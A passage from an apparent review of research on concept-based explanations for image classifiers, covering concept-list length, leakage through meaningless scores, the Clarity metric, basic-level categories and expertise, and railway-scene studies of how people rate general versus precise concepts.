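| CIFAR10 (objects) | 10 | 88.6 | 85.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR100 (objects) | 100 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 87.0 | 83.6 |
| CUB (bird species) | 200 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 85.2 | 80.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 365 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 1,000 | 73.1 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 |

The average loss is 5.4 points with ResNet50 and 3.3 points with ViT-L/14, the stronger encoder. The limit on concepts may explain only part of this loss, because the two models also differ in other ways. When Du and colleagues raised the NEC of their own model from 30 to 50, 100 and all concepts, accuracy rose only slightly, with the largest gain on Places365.

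Their model shortens the list by subtracting the same amount from all of a class's weights and setting any negative results to zero. It picks the amount so that the remaining weights add up to a chosen total. If the weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the total is 0.3, it subtracts 0.3 and leaves 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the total is 0.05, only the first concept remains. The paper calls this total the temperature and states at one point that a higher temperature leaves fewer concepts, but in its formula and training schedule, a lower temperature leaves fewer.

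Simply keeping the 30 most effective concepts was often much less accurate than the full method. With ViT-L/14, it reached 68.2% on birds and 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% and 80.6% for the full method. On CIFAR10, there was almost no difference. So a designer whose short list loses too much accuracy may be able to recover some of it by choosing the concepts better.

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) instead varied the size of the whole vocabulary. They found that average accuracy across CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and CUB was "reasonable" with 50 concepts and had nearly stopped improving by 300. These vocabulary sizes aren't comparable with an NEC of 30, because the model doesn't restrict how many concepts each class uses.

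Their model is nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier built on the same encoder, averaging 86.97% over 11 image collections compared with 87.38%. But the researchers tried only values of 650 or more for the number of concepts used per image, and users see only the top three. In a rating study, 39 volunteers judged whether these top concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. They didn't rate the hundreds of other concepts that also contributed.

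Strictly limiting the number of concepts per image can hurt a model's performance. *Clarity* reports a test on the bird photographs in which the model could use only the highest-scoring concepts from a vocabulary of 312. Precision is the share of selected concepts that people had marked as present in the photograph. The last row of the table is calculated from precision.

| Concepts kept per photograph | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
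|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 22.6% | 34.1% | 47.8% | 60.7% | 70.8% |
| Precision | 80% | 75% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| Wrong concepts on the list | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 39.5 |

Going from 32 concepts to 64 improves accuracy by 10 points but adds 25 wrong concepts and only 7 correct ones. Some of the wrong concepts are unavoidable, since the bird photographs shown as examples have only 28 to 34 correct concepts each.

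The best gated model did far better, identifying 77.5% of species with about 11 concepts per photograph. One likely reason is that its gates select concepts that distinguish species, while the highest scores may belong to concepts that many species share. The pattern of open gates could also carry information about the species that is unrelated to what the concepts mean, because the model calculates the gates directly from the encoder's output and training rewards gates that lead to the right species.

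### How meaningless concepts can give correct predictions

Researchers call this kind of hidden information leakage, and it can also pass through the concept scores themselves. Suppose an encoder describes each image with only two numbers, a and b, and the ideal score for a certain species is 3a + b. Now take two meaningless scores and name them:

wing = a + b
beak = a − b

Then 2 × wing + beak = 3a + b, exactly the score the model needs. According to the explanation, the wing would matter twice as much as the beak, although neither score measures any part of the bird. The model couldn't reproduce the score from "wing" alone.

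Srivastava and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the encoder's output has d numbers and each of k concept scores is a random mixture of them, the expected squared error in reproducing a class score is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and zero otherwise.

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the original classifier, and λ_max is the largest variance of the encoder's output in any direction. ViT-L/14 produces 768 numbers, so 768 random concepts would lose nothing. With 384 concepts, the bound is half its maximum, and with 5 it is still above 99% of the maximum.

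Gong and colleagues use the ViT-L/14 encoder, keep only concepts that are mathematically independent of one another, and describe each image with at least 650 concepts. Almost any independent set of that size would preserve most of the encoder's information, so their near-perfect match with the ordinary classifier is little evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The accuracy with 50 concepts is a better test. With small lists, their selection method also clearly outperformed choosing concepts at random from the same candidates.

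The proof is the main reason for reporting accuracy at a fixed NEC. If each class can use only five concepts, random scores are much less able to reproduce the original classifier. This protection is incomplete because the proof concerns a limit on the whole vocabulary, while a model with an NEC of 5 can still pick the five most convenient scores from thousands.

*Clarity* uses two gated models to show that a short concept list can still be mostly false. One model learned its concept scores from human labels of bird photographs. The other took its scores from CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image.

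| Source of concept scores | Species identified correctly | Concepts per photograph | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% |
| CLIP | 76.4% | about 14 | 18% |

The CLIP version is almost as accurate, but only two or three of its 14 concepts are correct, a precision of about 18%. This is not much better than choosing at random, since a model that selected nearly the whole vocabulary in a separate test had a precision of about 11%. A reader could not tell this from the length of the list or the accuracy of the model.

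Srivastava and colleagues try to prevent false concepts by training the scores on what an object detector finds in each image. They also drop concepts that the detector never finds, which removes suggestions such as "loud music". However, the detector is given only the concepts listed for the image's own class. If a species has a yellow beak but its list doesn't mention one, the training data records the yellow beak as absent. The labels may therefore still contain some information about the class that isn't visible in the picture.

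### Combining length, correctness and accuracy

The Clarity score, which gives *Clarity* its name, is meant to identify models that fail in any of these ways. It is the harmonic mean of sparsity S (the share of concepts switched off), precision P and accuracy A:

Clarity = 3SPA / (PA + SA + SP).

A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. The lists of 20 and 54 concepts that two models selected for the same photograph, mentioned earlier, show this. People had marked 13 of the 102 available concepts as present, and both models found most of them. If we assume each model labels 60% of photographs correctly, the scores for the two lists are as follows.

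| List | Sparsity | Precision | Assumed accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 concepts, 10 correct | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 54 concepts, 11 correct | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Most of the difference comes from precision. When the vocabulary is large, sparsity barely affects the Clarity score. With the 312 bird concepts, a precision of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.7, a list of 10 concepts scores 0.67 and a list of 30 scores 0.66. A reader would surely notice that the second list is three times as long. Adding unused concepts to the vocabulary would raise the score without changing the list people read.

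Calculating precision requires people to have marked the concepts in every test image. This rules out most large image collections, and any mistakes in the marking affect the score.

### Did the human study measure understanding or trust?

The researchers tested the score with 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Pairing 100 bird photographs with eight models gave 800 combinations, and each participant judged 30. Participants saw the concepts the model had used, up to the cap of 70, with a number for each one's contribution. Green marked concepts that supported the classification and red marked those that opposed it.

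Participants then rated whether the model had classified the bird correctly, from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). The researchers averaged these ratings for each model and called the result trust. The table shows how strongly trust correlated with other properties of the models.

| Property of the model | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
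| Precision | 0.94 |
| Sparsity | 0.63 |
| Accuracy | −0.47 |

These correlations rest on only eight models. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation between precision and trust runs from 0.70 to 0.99, so the study can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The models also fall into two groups. Those that learned concepts from human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that used CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate highly with trust.

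The ratings measure how convincing the lists looked, not how well people understood the models. A participant who answered "almost sure it's right" every time would record the highest possible trust, however often the model was wrong. The researchers could have tested whether the lists helped by comparing each rating with whether the model was correct. They argue that people can't reliably judge the model's correctness from lists with low Clarity, but they report only average ratings. Participants also never had to predict which species the model would choose, so the study didn't test forward simulation.

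One reason for caution is that the study found no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. The correlation between trust and accuracy was negative, though with only eight models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). People probably lost confidence when the concepts didn't match the bird. That is a sensible reaction to a false explanation, but a model can give a false explanation and still name the right species, as the CLIP version often did.

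The study also provides little evidence about the effect of list length. The correlation between sparsity and trust was not significant (p = 0.09), and leaving sparsity out of the Clarity score did not weaken the score's correlation with trust. Participants may have cared more about whether the concepts were correct than about how many there were. But the models with shorter lists tended to have a larger share of correct concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness.

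## Coarse and fine concepts in explanations of image classifiers

Even with a limit on the number of concepts, designers of explanations still have to choose how coarse or fine the concepts should be. *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models* (Mishra and Rzeszotarski, 2021) found that people estimated a model's predictions better when the explanations balanced coarse and fine concepts. Research on everyday categories suggests why a middle level might help, but it also suggests that the best level depends on what the reader knows and which labels the reader has to tell apart.

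### What "balance" could mean

Classifiers often use low-level features of the data, which people find hard to interpret. To address this, Mishra and Rzeszotarski built a process for collecting more meaningful concepts for a dataset, then ran crowdsourced experiments on explanations that used conceptual information. They considered the granularity of concepts, which concerns the features in the data, and their context, which concerns the individual items the model classifies.

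The finding concerns how well people could predict the classifier's output (forward simulation), not which explanations they preferred, but the paper's abstract gives only the direction of the effect. It omits how much better people did, how many took part and which levels of granularity they saw, so a designer can't use it to choose between a coarse concept such as "wing" and a finer one such as "striped wing".

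A "balance" could mean that the best explanations use concepts from a single middle level, or that they combine coarse concepts with fine ones. In the first case, a designer should replace both "animal" and "buff-edged secondary feathers" with something in between, while in the second, the designer should keep both.

### Why "chair" is easier than "furniture"

The best-known argument for a middle level comes from Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), who proposed in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that people divide up the world most naturally at one level, called the basic level. "Chair" is at this level, between the broader "furniture" and the more specific "kitchen chair".

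They reason that categories serve two conflicting purposes. Narrow categories let people predict more about a thing from its name, while broad ones save them from making distinctions that don't matter. The basic level is the broadest level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

Rosch and colleagues express this with cue validity. The validity of an attribute as a cue to a category is the probability that something with the attribute belongs to the category. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum over the attributes that its members share:

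V(category) = Σ P(category | attribute).

Suppose a house contains 100 objects: 10 kitchen chairs, 10 armchairs, 20 tables and cupboards, and 60 things that are not furniture. The table gives the cue validities, where an attribute counts only if most members of the category have it.

| Attribute | Objects with it | Furniture | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands on the floor | 50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
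| Has a seat | 20 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Has a backrest | 20 | – | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Is made of bare wood | 20 | – | – | 0.50 |
| Total | | 0.80 | **2.40** | 1.70 |

"Furniture" has a low total because its members share so little. "Kitchen chair" has more attributes, but most of them also fit other chairs.

To test the idea, Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list the attributes of 90 kinds of object. Twenty students worked on each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) reports that the students listed significantly more attributes for basic names than for broader ones, and that narrower names added few new ones. In other experiments by Rosch and colleagues, people naming pictures used basic names most often. When people heard a category name and had to decide whether a picture belonged to it, they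 were fastest with basic names.

These results, which concern recognition and time, suggest that someone working through a checklist would find "chair" easier to judge than "furniture". Rosch and colleagues also found that the basic level is the broadest level at which members of a category have similar shapes, so a person looking for a chair knows roughly what outline to search for. These findings do not show that basic-level concepts help people predict what a model will do.

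It can also be hard to tell which level is basic. Rosch and colleagues initially put "trout" and "cardinal" at the middle level of their biological examples, because research on how languages name plants had suggested that basic categories were about that specific. But for their students, the basic categories were "fish" and "bird". A designer who picks the middle level of a scientific classification may therefore choose concepts that are too fine for most readers.

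### Kinds and parts

A concept can become finer in two ways. *(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (Trott, Chang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes specificity, as in "animal", "dog" and "pug", from granularity, as when someone views a forest as trees, branches or leaves. Researchers who explain image classifiers often use "granularity" both for moving from a whole to a part ("bird" to "wing") and for moving from a kind to a narrower kind ("wing" to "striped wing").

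The basic level concerns kinds of objects rather than their parts. It gives a reason to expect that people will recognise something as a chair more readily than as a kitchen chair, but it doesn't settle whether they will find "bird" or "wing" easier to use. Bird classifiers need concepts for parts such as wings because all their labels are birds, so the concept "bird" can't distinguish between them.

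Trott and colleagues note that in conversation, speakers may use a more specific word than the basic one when they need to avoid ambiguity. Someone pointing out the only dog in a park can say "the dog", but in a park full of dogs they may have to say "the pug".

### What experts add

Rosch and colleagues suspected that the basic level also depends on experience, because one of their participants, an airplane mechanic, answered questions about airplanes very differently from everyone else. Tanaka and Taylor tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience and most with more than twenty.

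In the first experiment, participants had two minutes to list the characteristics of each category, including "animal", "bird", "dog", four kinds of bird and four breeds of dog. The researchers counted only new features at each level, so if someone wrote "has wings" for both "bird" and "robin", it counted only for "bird". The participants were dog or bird experts, and none had extensive experience with both animals, so each served as an expert on one and a novice on the other.

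As novices, participants listed many more new features for the basic category than for the specific kinds, but as experts they listed almost as many for the specific kinds (p < 0.001 for the difference between the two patterns). Experts listed more features for the specific kinds than novices did, but those features were no more distinctive. About three-quarters of the features listed for specific kinds applied to only one of the four kinds, whether or not the participants were experts (75% and 74%).

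In the invented house, a furniture maker might know of a joint that all kitchen chairs have and no other object does. The joint has a cue validity of 1.00, so it raises the total cue validity for "kitchen chair" from 1.70 to 2.70, above the total for "chair".

In two further experiments, experts working in their own field used specific names as often as basic ones and recognised specific kinds as quickly as basic ones. They had kept the basic level and gained a more specific one that worked equally well, although people often describe this as a downward shift in the preferred level. An explanation for experts can therefore use both coarse and fine concepts.

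This may not apply to every kind of expertise. Tanaka and Taylor cite an earlier study by Murphy and Wright in which expert clinical psychologists had less distinctive categories than novices did. They suggest that abstract categories, such as those used in psychological assessment, may be structured differently from object categories. The birdwatcher result is therefore a better guide to what a botanist might want from a plant classifier than to what a psychologist might want from a diagnostic tool.

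### One bird at three levels

A hypothetical classifier shows how the reader's knowledge and the set of labels interact. It labels each photograph as one of eight animals, four of which are birds. Two of the birds have boldly patterned wings, and one of these also has buff (pale yellowish-brown) edges on its secondary feathers, the flight feathers along the inner part of the wing.

The reader has a reference picture of each animal. The explanation names one concept that led to the model's prediction, and the reader uses it to work out which label the model chose. If the concept fits more than one label, the reader guesses among those.

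| Concept in the explanation | Labels a novice can't rule out | Novice's chance | Labels an expert can't rule out | Expert's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-like shape | 4 | 25% | 4 | 25% |
| Wing pattern | 2 | **50%** | 2 | 50% |
| Buff-edged secondary feathers | 4 | 25% | 1 | **100%** |

The novice does best with the middle concept. The finest concept contains the most information, but a novice who doesn't know which feathers are the secondaries learns from it only that the animal has feathers, which is no more useful than "bird-like shape". The expert does best with the finest concept, but does no better than the novice when both are given the coarsest.

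If the explanation gave all three concepts, the novice's chance would be 50% and the expert's 100%. Mixing levels, the second kind of balance, would therefore suit both readers, but it would make the list longer and would work only if novices could ignore the concepts they don't understand.

The best level of detail also depends on the task. If the reader only needs to know whether the model chose a bird, "bird-like shape" is enough for any reader. If the reader has to find the concept in the photograph, as in the scene study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, even an expert might miss a buff edge in a blurred picture.

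This example leaves out the risk that a finer concept is wrong. The railway-scene experiment in the next section uses real participants to compare general and precise concepts.

### How people organise concepts for themselves

A designer could also look at the concepts people choose when nobody gives them a list. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis*, Eschner, Kramml and colleagues (2026) gave 20 students and staff from computing-related fields 100 AI-generated pictures of people in different occupations. Participants explored the pictures on a large touch table for about 45 minutes and used a laptop to write down concepts describing similarities and differences between them. They could also connect related concepts with lines.

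The participants' concept maps contained 9 to 94 concepts, with a median of 28. Most participants grouped their concepts under broader headings, which the researchers call facets. For example, "hair colour" is a facet that contains the concept "brown". Participants had a median of six facets, and 14 of the 20 mostly drew separate clusters, usually with a facet in the middle and its concepts around it. Very few drew a deep hierarchy like that of a scientific classification.

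Twelve participants said they usually named a facet first and then added finer concepts under it. They seem to have balanced coarse and fine concepts by using the coarse ones to organise the fine ones. They produced more concepts than participants who described their approach as unstructured, with medians of 45 and 20 (p = 0.010). Naming facets first may have helped them think of more concepts, or people with more concepts to write down may have needed facets to organise them.

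The median of 28 concepts isn't comparable to the proposed limit of 32, because participants were describing 100 pictures, with no classifier involved, rather than reading an explanation of one prediction. When people describe pictures freely, they also don't aim for the shortest list that would tell the pictures apart. Seven yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 2⁷ = 128 pictures, but the typical map had four times as many concepts.

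The maps also differed greatly from person to person. After the researchers merged labels with the same meaning, 343 concepts remained, about 60% of which came from only one participant. The most common concept, "male", appeared in 15 of the 20 maps, and only 24 concepts appeared in at least five. Anyone who collects concepts from a crowd therefore has to decide whether to keep the many that only one person suggests. Keeping them all makes the vocabulary very long, but keeping only the popular ones loses most of the detail.

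Some of this detail would also be hard for a model to use. Eschner and colleagues tested whether CLIP gave higher scores to pictures that contained a concept than to those without it. It did so at least moderately well for only about a fifth of the concepts in a typical participant's map, but for 15 of the 24 most popular concepts. The researchers suspect that many of the others were too abstract or too specific. Eleven concepts, including "tattoos" and "siren", did not appear in any picture, so people apparently wrote down some things they expected to see.

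### Letting the user choose the level

If readers need different levels of detail, a method could let them choose. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, developed such a method for explaining individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. The method searches for concepts that occupy the parts of a picture to which a neuron responds more strongly.

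The user first writes one or more lists of concepts, ideally with a separate list for each level. A second model, which can look for any object described in words, then assigns every pixel to one concept from each list. Finally, the method searches for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", that best matches where the neuron is active. It measures the match by intersection over union:

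IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels. The invented figures below show how well three concepts would match it.

| Concept | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 5,000 | 950 | 950 / 5,050 = 0.19 |
| Wing | 1,600 | 700 | 700 / 1,900 = **0.37** |
| Striped wing | 300 | 280 | 280 / 1,020 = 0.27 |

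"Bird" covers almost everything the neuron responds to, but also much that it ignores. "Striped wing" is too narrow and misses much of what the neuron responds to. "Wing" has the best score, so it describes the neuron best, but a reader might find a coarser or finer concept easier to understand.

The user can let the method choose concepts from all the lists or restrict it to one. La Rosa and Gilpin demonstrate this on a neuron in a bird classifier. Using all the lists gave the best match. Restricting the method to whole-bird concepts showed that the neuron responded to certain species and colours, and restricting it to parts showed which parts of those birds the neuron responded to. The best-matching explanation had left out some of this information because it had room for only three concepts.

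If a user's list includes both "animal" and "cat", the second model has to pick one for each pixel of a cat, although both are correct, so La Rosa and Gilpin recommend a separate list for each level. The model also has to assign a concept to every pixel, so if a list leaves out something in the picture, the model may label it incorrectly. Adding "background" and "other" to the list helps only with some models. A reader who asks for only fine concepts could therefore get incorrect ones.

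La Rosa and Gilpin also tried making concepts coarser automatically. They compared explanations based on human labels with those based on the second model's labels. Where the labels differed, they looked for a broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and merged the concepts. Three rounds of merging reduced the vocabulary from 150 concepts to 101. They ruled out categories that were too general to be informative, such as "piece of furniture", which is also above the basic level in Rosch and colleagues' scheme. However, "cushion" and "pillow", which a reader would probably have merged first, stayed separate because WordNet had no suitable category for both.

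### Did anyone test adjustable explanations with people?

La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people through Prolific and excluded three who finished suspiciously quickly. Participants saw the image regions where a neuron was active and rated explanations from 1 to 5. They judged how many of the concepts appeared in the regions (alignment), how many matched the regions in granularity (precision) and how many would help with the classifier's task (relevance). The table compares the new method's explanations of the bird classifier with those of a method limited to a fixed list of everyday objects, including "bird".

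| Average rating | Fixed list | User-chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3.83 | 3.32 |
| Precision | 3.22 | 3.27 |
| Relevance | 2.59 | 4.30 |

The fixed list scored higher for alignment, as we would expect if it often produced "bird", which is true of every photograph. But people could see that such concepts do little to separate one species from another, and rated them much lower for relevance. This fits the bird example, in which the coarsest concept is the easiest to confirm and one of the least useful for prediction.

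The precision ratings, which were meant to capture granularity, are more surprising because they hardly differed between the two methods. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that non-experts find it hard to give the label "bird" a low rating. If so, people may not notice that a concept is too coarse unless they have to use it, which is a reason to measure their predictions as well as their opinions.

Each average rating also covers only about seven neurons, because the study divided 60 neurons per classifier among three methods and three kinds of rating. The methods were rated on different neurons, so some of the difference in ratings could come from the neurons rather than the methods.

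No participant chose a level, switched between levels or predicted what the classifier would do, so the study tested the explanations but not the benefit of adjusting them. The method would suit such a test well because its explanations contain at most three concepts at every level. Researchers could make the concepts finer without lengthening the list, which is difficult with an ordinary checklist.

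## Judging general and precise concepts in railway scenes

A concept can be too fine for readers who don't recognise it, such as novices who can't tell which feathers are the secondaries. It can also be too fine because it includes details that shouldn't affect the prediction. Suppose a model warns that a person near a railway track is in danger as a train approaches. If the model has learned to recognise a person close to the track, it should work at other places, but if the concept it learned also includes a particular grey shed behind the person, it may fail everywhere else.

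Two experiments at TU Dresden tested whether people value more general concepts. On average, participants did not judge the model more favorably for using them. In the first experiment, they rated concepts that left out a minor detail no higher than concepts that got the detail wrong.

### Reading a concept from five pictures

The explanations in these experiments consisted of five pictures that supposedly activated the model in a similar way to the picture it had just classified. They did not name the concept, so participants had to work out what the pictures had in common. The model probably uses the features that stay the same in all five pictures and ignores those that vary.

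In an invented example, a photograph shows a man in a red jacket close to the tracks and walking towards them, with a grey shed behind him. The model labels the scene "dangerous". The table shows what the five pictures would suggest about the model.

| Feature | If all five pictures share it | If it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the tracks | The model takes distance into account | The model may give false alarms about people at a safe distance |
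| Turned towards the tracks | The model takes direction into account | The model may confuse people leaving the tracks with people approaching them |
| Walking | The model may miss someone who is kneeling there | The model can recognise danger whatever the person is doing |
| Red jacket | The model may miss people in other colours | Clothing doesn't affect the model |
| Grey shed | The model may fail at other places | The model should work at other places |

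Ideally, the pictures would share the first two features and vary in the last two. "Walking" is harder to judge. A model that ignores it can recognise more kinds of danger, but someone walking towards the tracks will soon be on them, while someone standing nearby may stay there.

A shared feature may also just be common in the collection the pictures come from. If half the pictures show someone walking, five chosen at random will all show walking about 3% of the time. If 90% of the pictures come from one site, five chosen at random will all come from that site about 59% of the time. So a repeated background is good evidence that the model relies on it only if the collection contains many other backgrounds.

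### General concepts and wrong ones

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people from a university participant pool 60 railway scenes, each labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous". Müller put together all the decisions and explanations by hand, without a real model. For each scene, participants first said whether the decision was correct. They then saw five snippets from other pictures and answered "How well has the AI done its job?" on a scale from 0 to 100. They also wrote down what they thought the AI had seen and why they had given their rating.

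There were five types of snippet. The table describes each type using one of the six kinds of scene, a person walking towards the tracks, and gives average ratings across all six kinds. The last two columns are calculated by averaging the published ratings for "dangerous" and "not dangerous" decisions.

| Type of concept | What the snippets show | Average rating | Participant agrees with the decision | Participant disagrees |
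|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking towards the tracks | 62.8 | 89 | 37 |
| General | People on the tracks or about to be | 54.8 | 77 | 32 |
| Wrong action | People standing close to the tracks | 56.6 | 78 | 35 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, in varying positions relative to the tracks | 39.9 | 57 | 22 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing | 31.9 | 47 | 16 |

The type of concept had a large effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure compares the variation caused by the concept types with the variation in how individual participants responded to them.

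General concepts scored 8 points lower than precise ones (p < 0.001) and about the same as wrong actions (p > 0.9), although Müller had expected them to score as high as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. The second p-value is less conclusive than it looks because it is corrected for ten pairwise comparisons among five types. Without the correction, it could be as low as 0.09. But wrong actions scored slightly higher than general concepts, and a rough calculation from the other p-values suggests that any advantage general concepts had over wrong actions was at most 2 points.

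Participants were much stricter about a person's relation to the tracks. When this relation varied within a concept, ratings were 23 points lower than for precise concepts. When participants agreed that a scene was not dangerous, concepts with varying relations scored 48.9, about the same as irrelevant ones (50.5). No snippets showed the same wrong relation in all five pictures, so the study can't show whether people distinguish generalisation from consistent error when the feature is important.

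### Why generalisation might look like a mistake

Müller offers three explanations, one of which is that participants may not have noticed what the people in the snippets were doing. When participants described what the AI had seen, they mentioned the relation to the tracks in at least 87% of cases for every concept type except the irrelevant one. They mentioned an action in 56% of cases for precise concepts, 37% for general ones and 35% for wrong actions. Leaving out the action makes sense for a general concept, since "person on the tracks" describes it well, but it loses information about a wrong-action concept, in which all five people are doing the same thing. The similar percentages for these two types suggest that many participants didn't notice this difference, though Müller had asked for only a word or short phrase.

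Participants may also have assumed that the AI was supposed to find pictures as similar as possible. Some complained in their explanations that the snippets varied too much or did not match the scene closely enough, and nobody complained that they matched too closely. This evidence is limited, because only 4.2% of the explanations mentioned how much the snippets varied.

Third, Müller suggests that the precise concepts were already general enough. Their snippets showed different people in different clothes and places. "Walking" may also be a basic-level description of an action, as "chair" is of an object. If so, people might prefer "walking" to both "being on the tracks" and "tiptoeing".

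Participants may also have been right to rate some of the general concepts lower. Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 train drivers about pictures of possible collisions and found that the drivers reason about what people are doing and thinking. A driver might therefore have good reason to object to a model that ignores actions. The wrong actions also differed in seriousness. One replaced sitting on a platform bench with standing on the platform, which hardly changes the danger, while another replaced looking away from the train with looking at it, which matters a lot. The published averages combine all six kinds of scene, so they can't show whether participants were more forgiving of the less serious errors.

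### A feature that should not matter

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) varied the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action in the concept pictures. They also varied a clearly irrelevant feature they had added, the background. All the pictures came from a railway testing facility, and their backgrounds differed only superficially.

The 59 participants each rated a simulated AI 128 times. Each of the four features matched the classified picture in either all five concept pictures or only two or three of them. This gave 16 combinations, so the researchers could estimate each feature's effect separately.

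Müller and Klausing also warned participants about excessive precision. In an instruction video, they used the example of recognising a dog to explain that concept pictures can be too similar to the classified picture, which raises doubts about whether the AI is robust enough to recognise other pictures.

| Feature | Rating when the same | Rating when varied | Difference | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
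| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 | 0.465 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 | 0.405 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 | 0.466 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 | 0.046 |

Participants preferred the AI to retain all three relevant features (p < 0.001 for each). Action changed ratings by only about half as many points as distance, but its partial eta squared is as large because participants responded to it more consistently.

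Participants showed no significant preference between varied and identical backgrounds (p = 0.10). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 points in favour of varied backgrounds to 3.1 points in favour of identical ones. So despite the warning, participants gave the AI almost no credit on average for ignoring the background. The study had no group without the warning, so we can't tell whether the warning reduced a stronger preference for identical backgrounds.

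In a conference abstract about the first study, *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, Müller suggests that people expect AI systems to be "maximally precise". The second study doesn't support such a general claim, since most participants (40 of 59) rated identical and varied backgrounds within five points of each other. Of the rest, 14 preferred identical backgrounds and 5 preferred varied ones, though some of their ratings may have differed by more than five points by chance.

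### Extra details and shortcuts

A model may use an irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant ones, which Müller and Klausing associate with overfitting, where a model learns its training pictures too closely. Or it may use the feature instead of the relevant ones, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, if all the dangerous scenes in the training data come from one place, the model may learn to recognise the place and ignore the person.

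In the experiment, five pictures that share the right distance, direction and action as well as the background would suggest overfitting. Participants rated these about the same as pictures with varied backgrounds (p = 0.70). Five pictures with the same background but people at varying distances from the tracks would suggest a shortcut. Here participants gave higher ratings when the background was the same (p = 0.010), so they seemed to reward the AI for the shared background, which should have worried them.

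Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match. People also sometimes keep unimportant details constant when they explain things, so that the important difference stands out. Participants could have read the repeated background this way, although the researchers call the idea highly speculative.

The evidence that people reward shortcuts is weaker than the evidence that they are indifferent to the background. The analysis included five factors, including whether the participant agreed with the decision, which gives 31 possible main effects and interactions. On average, chance alone would put one or two of these below p = 0.05. The interaction between background and distance had a p-value of 0.014, and the more complex interactions that refine this result were only just significant (p = 0.046 and 0.039).

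### Do low ratings mean poor understanding?

Neither study directly measured whether participants understood what the model relied on. A participant could notice that the background never changed, conclude that the model depended on it, and still give a high rating because the decision was correct. Another could give the same rating without looking at the background.

In the first study, the ratings depended more on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision than on its explanation. Participants rated the AI about 41 points higher when they agreed with its decision, and 31 points higher when its concepts were precise rather than irrelevant. An AI that seemed to have looked only at clothing scored 47 when participants agreed with its decision, while one with precise concepts scored 37 when they disagreed. Müller had told participants that they could decide how to weigh the decision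 and the concept, so this wasn't necessarily a misunderstanding.

Müller and Klausing acknowledge that participants may have answered an easier question than the one intended. They may have asked which features matter for danger, rather than which ones the model used, and ignored the background because it is irrelevant to danger. Müller's *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) supports this interpretation. In three experiments, participants rated an AI whose only task was to detect people. They knew it could not assess danger, but the position of people relative to the tracks still had the strongest effect on their ratings.

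Forward simulation would be a better test. One group would see five pictures with the grey shed in every background, and another would see five with varied backgrounds. Both would then predict the model's decision about the same man at a place with no shed. If participants understood the pictures, the first group should be less confident than the second that the decision would be "dangerous". The same predictions from both groups would be much stronger evidence of a misunderstanding than similar ratings are.

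Some evidence suggests that people can detect such flaws. Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept-based explanations helped people notice that a model relied on irrelevant features. But those features were usually easy to isolate, such as a watermark on a medical image. To spot a repeated background, people must compare several pictures while also paying attention to the person in them.

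### Beyond these scenes and participants

The studies were part of a project investigating how explainable AI can improve safety evaluations (TU Dresden, 2023). Safety evaluators may judge the pictures differently from the novice participants. AI specialists would probably be more suspicious of a repeated background, and train drivers might care more about actions.

The order of importance may also be specific to railways, where danger depends heavily on how close someone is to the tracks. If a model had to distinguish fighting from hugging, people would probably care more about the action than the location. Müller suggests testing whether people in that task would still be sensitive to errors in the most important feature and indifferent to how the model represents the others.

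With real models, reliance on irrelevant features might be even harder to notice. The five pictures might all show rural areas or sunny weather without repeating a background. If participants didn't object to exact repetition, they seem unlikely to object to these subtler similarities.

Müller proposes adding a label such as "being on tracks" to the pictures, which might help people see that the variation in actions is part of the concept. A designer could also pair a general concept with a precise one, since this mix can suit readers with different knowledge. Neither study tested these options. Both showed only one set of pictures per decision, so they provide no evidence about how many concepts an explanation should contain.

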